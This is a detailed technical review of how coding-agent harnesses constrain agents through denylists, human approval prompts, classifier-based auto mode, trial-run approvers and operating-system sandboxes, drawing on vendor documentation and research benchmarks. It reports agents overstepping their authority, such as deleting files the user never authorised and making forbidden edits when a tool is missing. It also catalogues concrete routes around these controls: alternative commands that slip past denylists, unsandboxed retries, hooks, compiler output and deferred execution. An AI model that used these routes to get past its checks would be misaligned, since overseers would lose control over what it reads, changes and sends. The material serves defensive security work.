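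Claude Code follows part of the rule by asking when it can't fully parse a command and applying a deny rule if any part of a line matches, even a part nested inside a loop. Codex is similarly strict about approval, since a rule that allows one simple command doesn't approve a complicated script. But OpenAI's description of how Codex handles such scripts implies a weakness in rules that forbid a program. If Codex doesn't split a script into separate commands, the rule won't match the program's name inside it, and the outcome depends on the sandbox and the approval setting.

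The order of the checks also matters, because a harness can correctly refuse a call and then let another component reverse the refusal. In Claude Code, a user's hook can't override a deny rule. But Anthropic says another kind of extension, called a mod, can approve a call that a deny rule would block, if the machine has no organization-managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login.

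### How complete denylists are in practice

Even if every command is read correctly, a denylist blocks only what its author thought to include. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) collected 1,709 denylists, containing 13,332 rules, from public projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. For each of seven file operations, such as reading or deleting a file, they took the lists that blocked at least one command for that operation and looked for other commands that did the same thing. Depending on the operation, between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of those lists failed to block at least one of these alternatives.

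Chen and Lin used a language model to propose alternatives and ran each one in a sandbox to confirm its effect. The gaps they counted are therefore real, and there are probably more that the model didn't suggest. Their assumption about intent is weaker, because they inferred what a list was for from the commands on it, and some developers may only have wanted to stop the most common form of an operation. They also left out network traffic, so their results don't show how well denylists prevent an agent from sending data.

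Two causes of these gaps had statistical support. Less popular commands were more likely to be missing from the lists, which suggests that developers didn't know about them. Commands with several uses were also missing from more lists, perhaps because developers needed them for ordinary work. The second cause makes the lists hard to repair. To block reading completely on a standard Debian Linux system, a developer would have to add 217 commands on average, and many projects couldn't function without some of them.

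Anthropic acknowledges that a deny rule for a shell command covers the form that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Such a rule is still useful because an agent that makes an honest mistake will probably make it with an ordinary command, which the rule can catch. The rule is much weaker against an agent that is determined to finish a task or is following an attacker's instructions, because that agent can try other commands when one is refused.

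Hermes, a harness from Nous Research, uses its denylist in a way that suits these strengths. Barbaste and colleagues found twelve patterns for catastrophic actions, such as erasing a disk or shutting down the machine, that Hermes blocks even when the user has turned off approvals. Hermes also checks commands against 47 other patterns for dangerous commands, after undoing some common ways of disguising text. Few projects need an agent to erase a disk, so a broad ban on doing so blocks almost no legitimate work. Preventing an agent from reading one particular file is harder, because the agent needs to read other files all the time.

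### A file the compiler may read but the agent may not

*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* describes an attempt by Shobhan Roy, a researcher at the University of Iowa, to protect particular files in this way. Roy's group uses Claude Code to work on a program that simulates fluid flow. Such programs often contain a group's own models of materials and chemical reactions, which may be unpublished or under a license that forbids sharing the algorithms. If the agent reads those files, their contents enter a transcript that leaves the machine. But the program won't build without them, and the agent has to build it and read the compiler's error messages to correct its edits.

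Roy wanted a rule that would let the compiler read the files but stop the agent from reading them, and none of the available controls could express it. The agent's shell starts the compiler under the same account, so the two reads are similar at the operating-system level. The container, an isolated environment in which the agent runs, determines which account and folders are available to the agent. Permission rules match a path or the text of a command, and the sandbox matches a path. None of these controls identifies the program doing the reading. Roy could give the model the whole rule in a plain-language instruction file, but the file can't enforce it.

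Roy then classified fifteen routes by which the contents could reach the agent. The container blocked none of them, because the protected files were in the project folder that the agent needed. The permission rules and the sandbox divided the routes as follows:

| What blocks the route | Number of routes | Kinds of route |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 | Familiar commands that print or encode a named file |
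| Sandbox only | 7 | Interpreters, features of the shell itself, links to the file, and programs started under another name |
| Permission rules only | 1 | The agent's built-in file-reading tool |
| Neither | 5 | A permitted build step, a compiler mode that prints source code, the project's version history, a hook script, and a separate tool server |

The sandbox did better on shell commands because it checks the path a process opens, however the command is written. It doesn't apply to the agent's built-in tools, which run inside the harness, so those still need the permission rules. Using both still leaves five routes open. The hook and the tool server run outside the sandbox. The version history contains copies of the protected files at paths the rules don't cover. The build needs to open the protected files, and the sandbox can allow this only by exempting the build's commands, which stay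 exempt whatever the agent asks them to print.

This falls short of Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation, because some routes go unchecked. Roy considers the compiler the most important of these routes, because the agent can exploit the same permission that the build needs.

Most of this classification comes from reasoning, not tests. The fifteen routes and four mechanisms, counting the instruction file, make 60 entries. Roy read four of them directly from the rules, took five from the vendor's documentation, and inferred another 21 from those sources or from how shells work. The remaining 30 cover the container and the instruction file, for which every entry is the same. Roy saw the harness refuse two routes, both on decoy files, and did not try the other thirteen. A successful attempt on the real files would have disclosed them, and a failed one would have shown only that one version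 of one command didn't work.

It is also a single deployment, and nobody else checked the classification. The exact split between the rules and the sandbox could change with the next version of Claude Code. The underlying reason should last longer, because on any harness, a rule about a command's text doesn't control which files the resulting process opens. Roy also found similar limits in other vendors' documentation. GitHub says its setting for excluding files from Copilot doesn't work in Copilot's command-line tool or agent mode, and Cursor says its ignore file can't stop the agent's terminal from reaching the files it lists.

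A control that enforced Roy's rule would have to act when a program opens a file and identify which program will use the contents. Rules that apply to a process and its child processes come closest, but the agent can start the compiler itself and read the compiler's output. Even a separate, trusted program that runs the build for the agent has to decide how much of the output to return, because an error message may quote a line of the protected code. Roy accepts this much disclosure because the agent couldn't correct its edits without the error messages.

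### What the rules cost to maintain

Over five weeks, Roy revised a denylist that protected the same two locations throughout. It grew from 14 rules to 488, then to 540, 556 and 586. The number of different commands on it rose from 10 to 128, 141 and 145, where it stayed in the last revision. That revision added 30 rules to correct an omission in which fifteen commands already on the list were blocked for a protected folder but not for a protected file, so the lack of new commands doesn't show that the list was nearly complete. Each rule covered one command and one location, so the format couldn't require both locations to have the same protection. Roy now generates the rules from one inventory of protected locations, which prevents that mistake but can't supply commands that nobody has thought of.

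The rules also got in the way of ordinary work. Roy's records for seven weeks contain 64 refused commands, and 54 of those were chains in which only one part had triggered a rule. One typical line deleted the old build folder, configured the project and compiled it. The deletion matched a rule against destructive commands, so the harness also refused the two steps that no rule prohibited. Refusing the whole line is the cautious choice, since later commands often depend on earlier ones, but the agent then has to work out which part triggered the refusal and try again.

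Few of the refusals involved the protected files. Roy attributes 28 to rules that confined the agent to particular places, such as one folder on a remote machine, and 26 to the rule against destructive commands. Five were deliberate tests of a boundary, four involved a protected location, and one fit no category. The records omit refusals by the built-in file tools, and Roy warns against using the counts to estimate a rate. The proportions would probably be very different in a project whose developers edit the protected files every day.

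## Who approves a command, and on what evidence

When permission rules don't settle whether a command may run, the harness can get a decision from the developer, from a model that reads the command, or from a model that also reads a record of what the command did in a trial run.

### How carefully people check

According to Anthropic, users approved roughly 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent. Anthropic attributes these high approval rates to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

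An approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful. Most of the commands an agent requests are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. If three requests in every hundred should be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent, and so would someone who refused three in every hundred at random. To tell the two reviewers apart, researchers have to know which requests were dangerous.

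Anthropic commissioned a study of permission prompts with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Once in each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. That decline supports the idea that fatigue makes people more likely to approve commands, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even fresh testers usually approved the command. The testers were working in a test environment, and developers may take more care with their own files.

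Another reason is that an approval prompt often contains too little information to judge the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, and counted inadequate user review as a cause in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Reading such a prompt more closely wouldn't help unless the developer also opened the files that the command runs.

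Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and are easier to understand, but users may reject them because they are poor rather than dangerous.

Developers who review generated code carefully may still approve an agent's commands without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

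Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Practitioners' decisions to approve an action depended on its risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where the agent was running. The study warns against designing harnesses to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just have been tired. A "don't ask again" button has this problem because it turns one hurried answer into a rule.

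Writing rules in advance may not work better than approving actions one at a time or leaving the review to a model. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either alternative.

In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users automatically approve everything in about 20 percent of sessions, and the increase in interruptions with experience is not large. Interrupting works for mistakes that develop slowly, such as an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program, but it does little about a command that deletes a folder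 or sends a key, which may finish before anyone can react.

Many users have stopped reviewing commands. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. If a model didn't review these users' commands, probably no one would.

### A model that reads the command

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview on March 24, 2026. In August, Anthropic began making it the default for individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan have started in auto mode since version 2.1.283.

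In auto mode, the second model is a classifier that allows or blocks the actions it reviews. As Anthropic described it at launch, it checks shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project. Reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier, as do actions that match the user's narrower allow rules. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, such as one that permits every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

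The classifier works in two stages. A quick first pass answers yes or no without reasoning, and errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model examines the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. In Anthropic's launch tests, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4 percent, but raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent.

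The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool output, because an outsider's instructions usually arrive there. A separate check scans tool output for signs of prompt injection and adds a warning for the agent if it finds any.

This protects the classifier but also withholds some evidence from it. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier can examine the script, because the text was part of an earlier tool call. In the failing-test job, however, the test suite and Makefile were already in the repository, so the classifier wouldn't receive their contents even if the agent had just read them.

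After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user. If the session has no user to ask, Claude Code ends it.

The 17 percent figure comes from 52 real actions that Anthropic employees had refused or that someone flagged afterwards. About nine of these were missed, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. The 0.4 percent figure comes from 10,000 tool calls in employees' ordinary work and is much more precise, at least for work like theirs.

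In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change, for instance, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history of a shared branch. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who run the agent without checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

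### How auto mode did in other tests

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) was published on April 4, eleven days after the preview began. The researchers wrote 128 requests for operations work, such as cleaning up old files, and deliberately left unclear which items the agent could touch or how risky the work was. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November test of a much later version on the same requests.

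| Test | Version or date | What it covered | Dangerous or unauthorized actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Launch, March 2026 | 52 overeager actions and 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues | April 2026 | 253 actions on ambiguous requests | 81.0% overall, 70.3% of those the classifier checked | 31.9% of those the classifier checked |
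| Anthropic | August 2026 | 1,053 trials with clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues | Version 2.1.311, November 2026 | 76 actions on ambiguous requests | 54% | 37% |

Part of the gap in April came from actions the classifier never checked. When an expected command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same result by editing a project file, and auto mode allows such edits without review. These edits made up 36.8 percent of the actions that changed something.

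The rest of the gap depends largely on what counts as a miss. Yang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old experiment files from a range of tickets. The answer key permits removing only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. Across the three products they tested, 132 of the 143 unauthorized actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the output of earlier tool calls, so no reviewer could have applied it. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, auto mode's miss rate on the same actions fell from 67 to 8 percent, and the share of authorized actions it blocked fell from 42 to 2 percent. Codex had missed 93 percent in the original runs and Qwen Code, an open-source agent, had missed 80 percent. Both improved in the same way.

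So the high figures mostly measure what happens when a user gives vague instructions. They still count against the classifier, since Anthropic instructs it not to assume authorization the user hasn't given. By that standard, it should have blocked many of these deletions because the requests were vague.

Clear rules also make additional evidence useful. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner appears in the output of an earlier query. Yang and colleagues tested ten model configurations on such cancellations. Given clear rules, the models missed 60 percent of the unauthorized ones without the tool output and 4 percent with it. Anthropic's decision to withhold tool output therefore makes some unauthorized commands harder to catch, although Yang and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could use the output to mislead the models.

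For prompt injection, Anthropic cites an evaluation it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against its newer models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks off, so there were very few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex give a better idea of what a reviewer can add, because the attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Codex's automatic reviewer on. The developer Simon Willison wants "more independent confirmation" of the Claude result, and suggests testing a malicious package that comes with instructions for the agent.

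### Running the command before deciding

Better instructions can't tell a reviewer what a program will do. Caper, the system that Wu and colleagues built for cases like the two Makefiles described earlier, finds out by running the command:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command in that container with the network off. It records the command's system calls, which are requests to the kernel to open a file, start a program or make a connection, and keeps the output from the agent.
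3. It condenses the record into a short effects report.
4. A separate model receives the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report, and decides whether to allow or block the command.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

An allowed command runs only once, so the approver judges the same execution that Caper then keeps. This avoids the risk that a program behaves well in a trial run but differently in the real one.

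The report lists output, attempted connections and lasting changes to files, along with the process responsible and what that process had read beforehand. For small text files, it includes an excerpt of the changes. It also lists any read of a credential file, but omits the secret. On one of the benchmarks, the typical report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full record.

In one task, the agent ran a script from the repository that was supposed to check the project's dependencies. The script read the .env file and tried to contact outside addresses. Nothing in the command's text suggested this, but the report listed both actions, and the approver blocked the command. In another task, the user asked for a database migration, and the project's migration command also dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. After the block, the agent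 backed up the database and ran only the migration script. Auto mode had let the original command through.

### Harm in realistic projects

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on *SABER*, a benchmark by Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026). The benchmark contains 716 tasks, each in its own isolated project with a legitimate user request. Some projects contain malicious instructions. Others contain none but offer the agent a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. The rest contain warnings that the requested action would be unsafe there. The scoring combines rules about harmful commands and changes with a language model's judgment.

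An approver has many harmful actions to catch even when nobody is attacking. Hu and colleagues tested 13 models without an approver. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, still caused harm in 54.7 percent of runs, excluding those in which the model failed to do the job or refused without good reason. Averaged across the models, risky shortcuts led to harm almost as often as malicious instructions did (68.3 versus 70.1 percent).

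Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that need only a shell, and computed their main results from the tasks that had a verdict for every system. They also corrected scoring errors, such as counting a script as executed when the agent had only written it. With GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, the share of tasks that ended in harm was 19.7 percent without approval, 14.8 percent with auto mode and 6.7 percent with Caper. Under the original scoring, Caper's share was 9.0 percent, still the lowest.

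With Caper, the agent safely completed 48.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 57.4 percent without approval, and it more often declined or stopped to ask. The choice of agent affected harm even more than the choice of approver. Without approval, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7 percent of tasks.

For this comparison, Wu and colleagues ran auto mode in Claude Code 2.1.288 with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so it differed somewhat from the product Anthropic ships. In a fairer comparison, they also ran Caper inside Claude Code with the same two models. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper there reduced the rate of harmful outcomes from 14.8 to 10.0 percent.

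### Dangerous commands and their harmless twins

An approver could prevent nearly all harm by refusing nearly everything. Wu and colleagues designed the second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, to expose this. They built 102 dangerous tasks from 13 small projects in a test suite by Zhong and colleagues. In each task, the user asks the agent to do a routine job by running a particular tool. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user never mentioned. The harmful step is hidden at different depths, from a readable script to a compiled program.

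Each dangerous task has a harmless twin that differs only in its tool, which does nothing harmful, so blocking the twin is always a mistake. Because the request, command and project files are the same, an approver that hasn't examined the tool or its effects has no basis for treating the two differently.

| System | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Twins blocked |
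|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | 17.6% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |

Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9 percent of the dangerous tasks and blocked the harmless twins at the same rate. Caper blocked 84.3 percent of the harmful commands and one of the 102 harmless twins.

The researchers then changed what Caper's approver received. With only the conversation and the command, the approver let 17.6 percent of dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8 percent of the twins. Next, a model read the command and the files it referred to, and predicted the effects for the approver. Harm fell to 3.9 percent, lower than with the real effects report, but the approver still blocked 61.8 percent of the twins. A prediction didn't settle whether a command was safe, especially for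 compiled programs, which the model couldn't read. The approver blocked every twin of that kind. With the observed effects, it could be less strict when nothing bad had happened.

Most real commands are harmless, so a developer whose approver blocked more than half of routine tool runs would soon turn it off. But hidden damage is more common in the benchmark's tools than in ordinary work, so the benchmark's harm rates don't predict what a developer would experience.

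Removing the excerpts of changed text from the report raised harm from 7.8 to 13.7 percent, because an overwritten file then appeared only as one whose size had changed. When a weaker model was the approver, the report reduced blocked twins from 53.9 to 4.9 percent, but harm was 33.3 percent with the report and 25.5 percent without it.

### Keeping changes provisional

YoloFS, a filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, leaves the final decision to the user but postpones it. It stages changes, storing them separately and leaving the original files alone until the user commits them. The agent works as though the changes were real but can't commit them. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before any program opens a sensitive file.

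In the researchers' own test, agents noticed and reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In the other three, the agent mistook the damage for part of the job, but the changes stayed staged, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS matched the normal success rate of 99 percent with fewer questions to the user.

It did less well in Wu and colleagues' tests, where 35.3 percent of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm. The agent reversed changes in 66 of the 102 runs, and only three of those ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36 runs, and 33 of them ended in harm. An agent that has just chosen a command may not be the best judge of the result, which supports Caper's use of a separate approver.

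But the comparison left out the parts of YoloFS that depend on a person. Wu and colleagues reproduced only what the agent sees, and judged the changes before any user had reviewed them. A user who read the final list of changes might have rejected many of the harmful ones. One review at the end is less tiring than a hundred prompts, and it lets the user see which files changed. Neither study measured how carefully people would read the list.

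### Where a trial run falls short

Wu and colleagues ran each system once per task, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Caper's 7.8 percent on YoloFS-Ext has a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.0 to 14.7 percent. The gap between Caper and auto mode on that benchmark is far too large for chance to explain.

Neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows how Caper works. Such an attacker could write a program that detects the sandbox or waits to do damage, or could spread a harmful change over several commands that each look innocent. The attacker could also put text in a file, hoping the report would carry it to the approver, which is a language model and might follow it. Caper tells the approver to treat everything in the report as evidence, not instructions, but a model can disregard that. Caper also reviews only shell commands, so it would miss a harmful edit made with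 the file tools, at least until a command ran the edited file.

The extra time is modest. The typical decision took 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about half a second to an allowed command. The average cost of a SABER task rose from $0.006 to $0.019, mostly because of the approver. The relative increase is large because the agent itself was cheap to run.

A harder problem is that Caper has to keep the network off during the trial, because it can undo only local changes. In the failing-test job, a test that needs the company's database would fail to connect. Wu and colleagues suggest sending such traffic to a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder answer. The approver would then know what the test had tried to send, but the agent still wouldn't know whether its fix works with the real database. Only a real connection would show that, and the approver must decide whether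 to allow it before anyone has seen the result.

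## Limiting the files and network that commands can reach

An approver has to predict what a command will do, or else let it run and judge the result. A sandbox doesn't require this prediction, because the developer chooses in advance which files and servers commands can reach, and the operating system holds every program to those limits. NVIDIA expects such limits to make most rules about specific commands redundant, although the rules may still help if someone misconfigures the sandbox.

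Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies these limits on a developer's own machine. It covers each shell command the agent runs and every process that command starts. The sandbox uses Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS, or, on Linux, bubblewrap, a tool that starts a program with a restricted view of the machine. It doesn't work directly on Windows, so to use it, Windows users have to run Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's way of running Linux on Windows. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the sandbox is off by default.

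### A test run inside the sandbox

Suppose the developer turns on the sandbox and the agent runs the failing test. When the test runner opens a source file, the operating system checks the user ID as usual and then applies the sandbox's rules. By default, these rules let commands read almost anything on the computer that the developer can read.

Writing is much more restricted. The test can write only to the project folder, any other folders the developer has added to the session, and a temporary folder that Claude Code provides. If one of the project's packages tries to change a file elsewhere in the home folder, the operating system blocks the change and the package gets an error.

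The test has no direct route to the network. On Linux, it runs in a separate network namespace, a private set of connections with no link to the real ones. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks almost every connection except the one to a proxy, a program that forwards traffic. Claude Code runs the proxy on the same machine but outside the sandbox. It also sets standard environment variables that direct other programs to the proxy. When a package installer tries to reach a server, the proxy checks the server's name against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. If the name isn't on the list, the proxy holds the connection until it is approved or denied.

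In Manual mode, the user decides whether to allow the server, either for the session or permanently. NVIDIA advises against remembering such approvals, because an attacker could later use access that the user granted for a good reason. In auto mode, the agent lists the servers a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list together with the command. The classifier's approval lasts only while that command runs.

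In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the proxy allows connections to any server the developer hasn't blocked, unless a stricter setting is on. Users who start in this mode may therefore get little protection from the network limits, even with the sandbox on.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

If the sandbox limited only files, a malicious package could read whatever the file rules allowed and send it to any server. Stricter rules could protect the cloud key in the home folder, but the package could still send the source code, which the test has to read.

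If the sandbox limited only the network, the package couldn't send anything at first. But it could add a line to the terminal's startup file, and that line would run outside the sandbox, with full network access, the next time the developer opened a terminal. The package could also edit Claude Code's settings to loosen the limits on later commands. Anthropic lets users turn off only the file limits, but it warns about this risk and doesn't let a repository's settings turn them off.

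The default settings let commands read so much that protecting secrets depends heavily on the network limits. In the exercise in which Claude sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, a sandboxed command could still have read the credentials file. The network check would have been the only obstacle, and the employee, who had already pasted in the attacker's prompt, might have approved the unfamiliar address too. Anthropic concluded from the exercise that the defence has to come from both network controls and file limits that keep the credentials out of reach, but the sandbox's default settings provide only the network controls.

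Anthropic points out that isolation also doesn't change what Claude Code sends to the model. A key that a test prints in an error message can therefore still leave the machine.

Allowing so many reads is practical because compilers, shared libraries and a developer's own settings are usually outside the project, and many builds would fail without them. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex's Linux sandbox similarly starts with the whole filesystem readable and then makes particular folders writable.

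Developers can narrow this access. One Claude Code setting blocks sandboxed commands from reading the home folder and other places that hold user files, apart from the project and a few exceptions. Another withholds individual credential files and environment variables that the developer lists. Anthropic doesn't supply a built-in list of credentials, so a developer who turns on the sandbox and changes nothing else leaves the cloud key readable.

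The .env file is harder to protect because it is inside the project. According to Joshi, some ordinary work stops if the sandbox hides the file, but an agent that has read a malicious instruction can open it if the sandbox leaves it visible.

### Fewer interruptions

Turning on the sandbox can also reduce how often the agent has to ask for permission. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt because the sandbox limits the damage they can do. Rules that deny particular commands or require a prompt for them still apply.

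Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the sandbox, reports that permission prompts fell by 84 percent in the company's internal use. This doesn't show that the sandbox reduced harm, since a sandbox that allowed everything could reduce prompts even further. But fewer prompts may help users pay attention to the ones that remain, since testers in Anthropic's later study refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Auto mode has since replaced many of the same prompts with a classifier, so turning on the sandbox today would probably reduce prompts by less.

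Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported a smaller reduction. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, which Cursor published in February 2026, Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland write that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. At the time, a third of requests on supported systems ran in the sandbox. The two companies counted different things among different users, so the percentages don't show which sandbox is better.

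### What runs outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover the built-in file tools, hooks or tool servers (separate programs that give the agent extra tools), which is why it left some of Roy's routes open. Its list of allowed domains also doesn't limit the built-in tool that fetches web pages. Hooks and local tool servers run with the developer's full access.

Zed, another code editor with an agent, turned on its sandbox for all users in version 1.14, so developers don't have to enable it themselves. Its coverage is also partial, since the sandbox applies to the agent's terminal and web-fetching tools but not to its edit tool, tool servers or outside agents connected to the editor.

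Anthropic doesn't consider the built-in sandbox sufficient for fully unattended work. One alternative on the same machine is to run all of Claude Code inside the sandbox runtime, the open-source package that the built-in sandbox is based on. This puts the file tools, hooks and tool servers under the same limits as shell commands. Claude Code has to write to its own configuration folder and contact Anthropic's servers, so the developer must allow both, but block changes to any files in that folder that could start programs or grant permissions in a later session.

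Even a shell command can end up running outside the sandbox. If it fails in the sandbox, the model can request a retry without the limits. In Manual mode, the user sees a prompt labelled "unsandboxed", and in auto mode the classifier decides. In the mode that bypasses prompts, the retry runs without review. Normally, a permission rule that allows the command also approves the retry, so a developer who has saved a rule for the test command has also allowed the test to run outside the sandbox.

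Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can cause Claude Code to run a command outside the sandbox. A malicious package can't request an unsandboxed retry itself, but it could print an error message that encourages the model to request one. Developers can prevent this with a strict setting that turns off these retries.

The sandbox may also fail to start, for example if a Linux machine lacks bubblewrap. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without the sandbox. An organization that depends on the sandbox can configure Claude Code to exit instead.

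### What a path rule cannot express

A sandbox rule can't let the test read the database password but stop it from printing the password. Joshi explains that the rules match paths and operations, not what a program will do with a file.

The rules identify a file only by its name and location, so a command that can move a hidden file may be able to read it in its new place. Joshi therefore recommends that the sandbox also block creating, renaming or removing every hidden path and the folders above it. A command can still get around the rule through an existing hard link, which gives the same file a second name. Joshi checked sandbox rules with real commands but doesn't count this recommendation as fully tested.

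Programs can use some credentials without reading a file. A key agent, for example, holds login keys in memory and uses them for programs that connect to it. These programs often connect through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. On Linux, Claude Code needs an optional component to block these sockets.

Network rules can't allow a connection for only one purpose either. Claude Code's proxy checks the server's name, but by default it doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a package download from an upload to the same server.

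### Protecting files that run later

The sandbox guards against deferred execution with protected paths, which are files and folders that commands can't change even inside the writable project folder.

Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to the harness's settings and hooks, the settings folders of common editors, and shell startup files in the project. It also protects git's configuration, the scripts that git runs automatically, and files that would turn the project into a bare repository. These protections apply even if the developer has made the surrounding folder writable.

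The permission system's list of protected files, described earlier, affects what Claude Code approves before an action starts. The sandbox's list applies to processes already running, so a script can't change a protected file even if nobody noticed the change when approving the script.

Vendors differ on how much of an agent's configuration to protect. The policy that Betts and colleagues published for Cursor blocks changes to most of it but leaves the rules, commands and skills folders writable. Skills are packages of instructions that can include scripts. Leaving these folders writable lets the agent maintain its own instructions, but NVIDIA would protect them all, because a malicious instruction saved there could influence every later session.

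Claude Code and Zed differ on git in a similar way. Claude Code protects only part of the hidden folder where git stores the project's history, so a sandboxed command can still commit changes. Zed blocks writes to the whole folder and doesn't let the agent request an exception. Blocking the whole folder is easier to enforce completely, but the agent can't commit from inside the sandbox.

Protecting even a few files can interfere with ordinary work. A git command that switches to another version of the project fails if it has to replace a protected file. The developer then has to run the command outside the sandbox, even though the change may just be a colleague's updated editor settings.

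The operating system also affects how complete the protection is. In the standalone runtime, macOS checks each write as it happens, so the rules cover repositories that the agent creates during a session. On Linux, the runtime prepares its list at launch and doesn't protect files in folders created later. Anthropic advises users who leave a session unattended to review anything it created there afterward.

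According to The Next Web, Pillar Security reported weaknesses in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity in July 2026. In these cases, trusted programs later ran files that the agents had written.

### Tools that break, and time lost

Many development tools need access that a sandbox blocks. Docker, which runs programs in containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. On macOS, some command-line tools can't verify a server's certificate from inside the sandbox. On Linux, a browser used for testing may fail to start because it can't create its own sandbox inside the outer one.

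If a tool needs access to another folder or server, the developer can usually allow it and keep the tool sandboxed. If the tool can't work in the sandbox at all, the developer can exclude its command, but the command then runs with the developer's full access.

The failing test may need such an exclusion because most database drivers ignore the proxy settings and try to connect directly, so they fail even when the database's server is on the allowed list. Running the database on the developer's own machine doesn't help on Linux, where a sandboxed command can't directly reach services outside the sandbox. On macOS, a setting allows local connections, but only to every service on the machine at once.

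For a case like this, Anthropic suggests excluding one script from the sandbox and adding a rule that requires approval each time it runs. The approval is important because the agent can edit a script in the project and then run it outside the sandbox. When the test needs the real database, the developer must therefore again judge a command before it runs, with no sandbox to limit the damage from a mistake.

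Stronger isolation also has drawbacks. Betts and colleagues rejected containers for macOS because they run only Linux programs, and virtual machines because they start too slowly and use too much memory. The team chose Seatbelt even though it has been deprecated since 2016, noting that other important software, including Chrome, still uses it.

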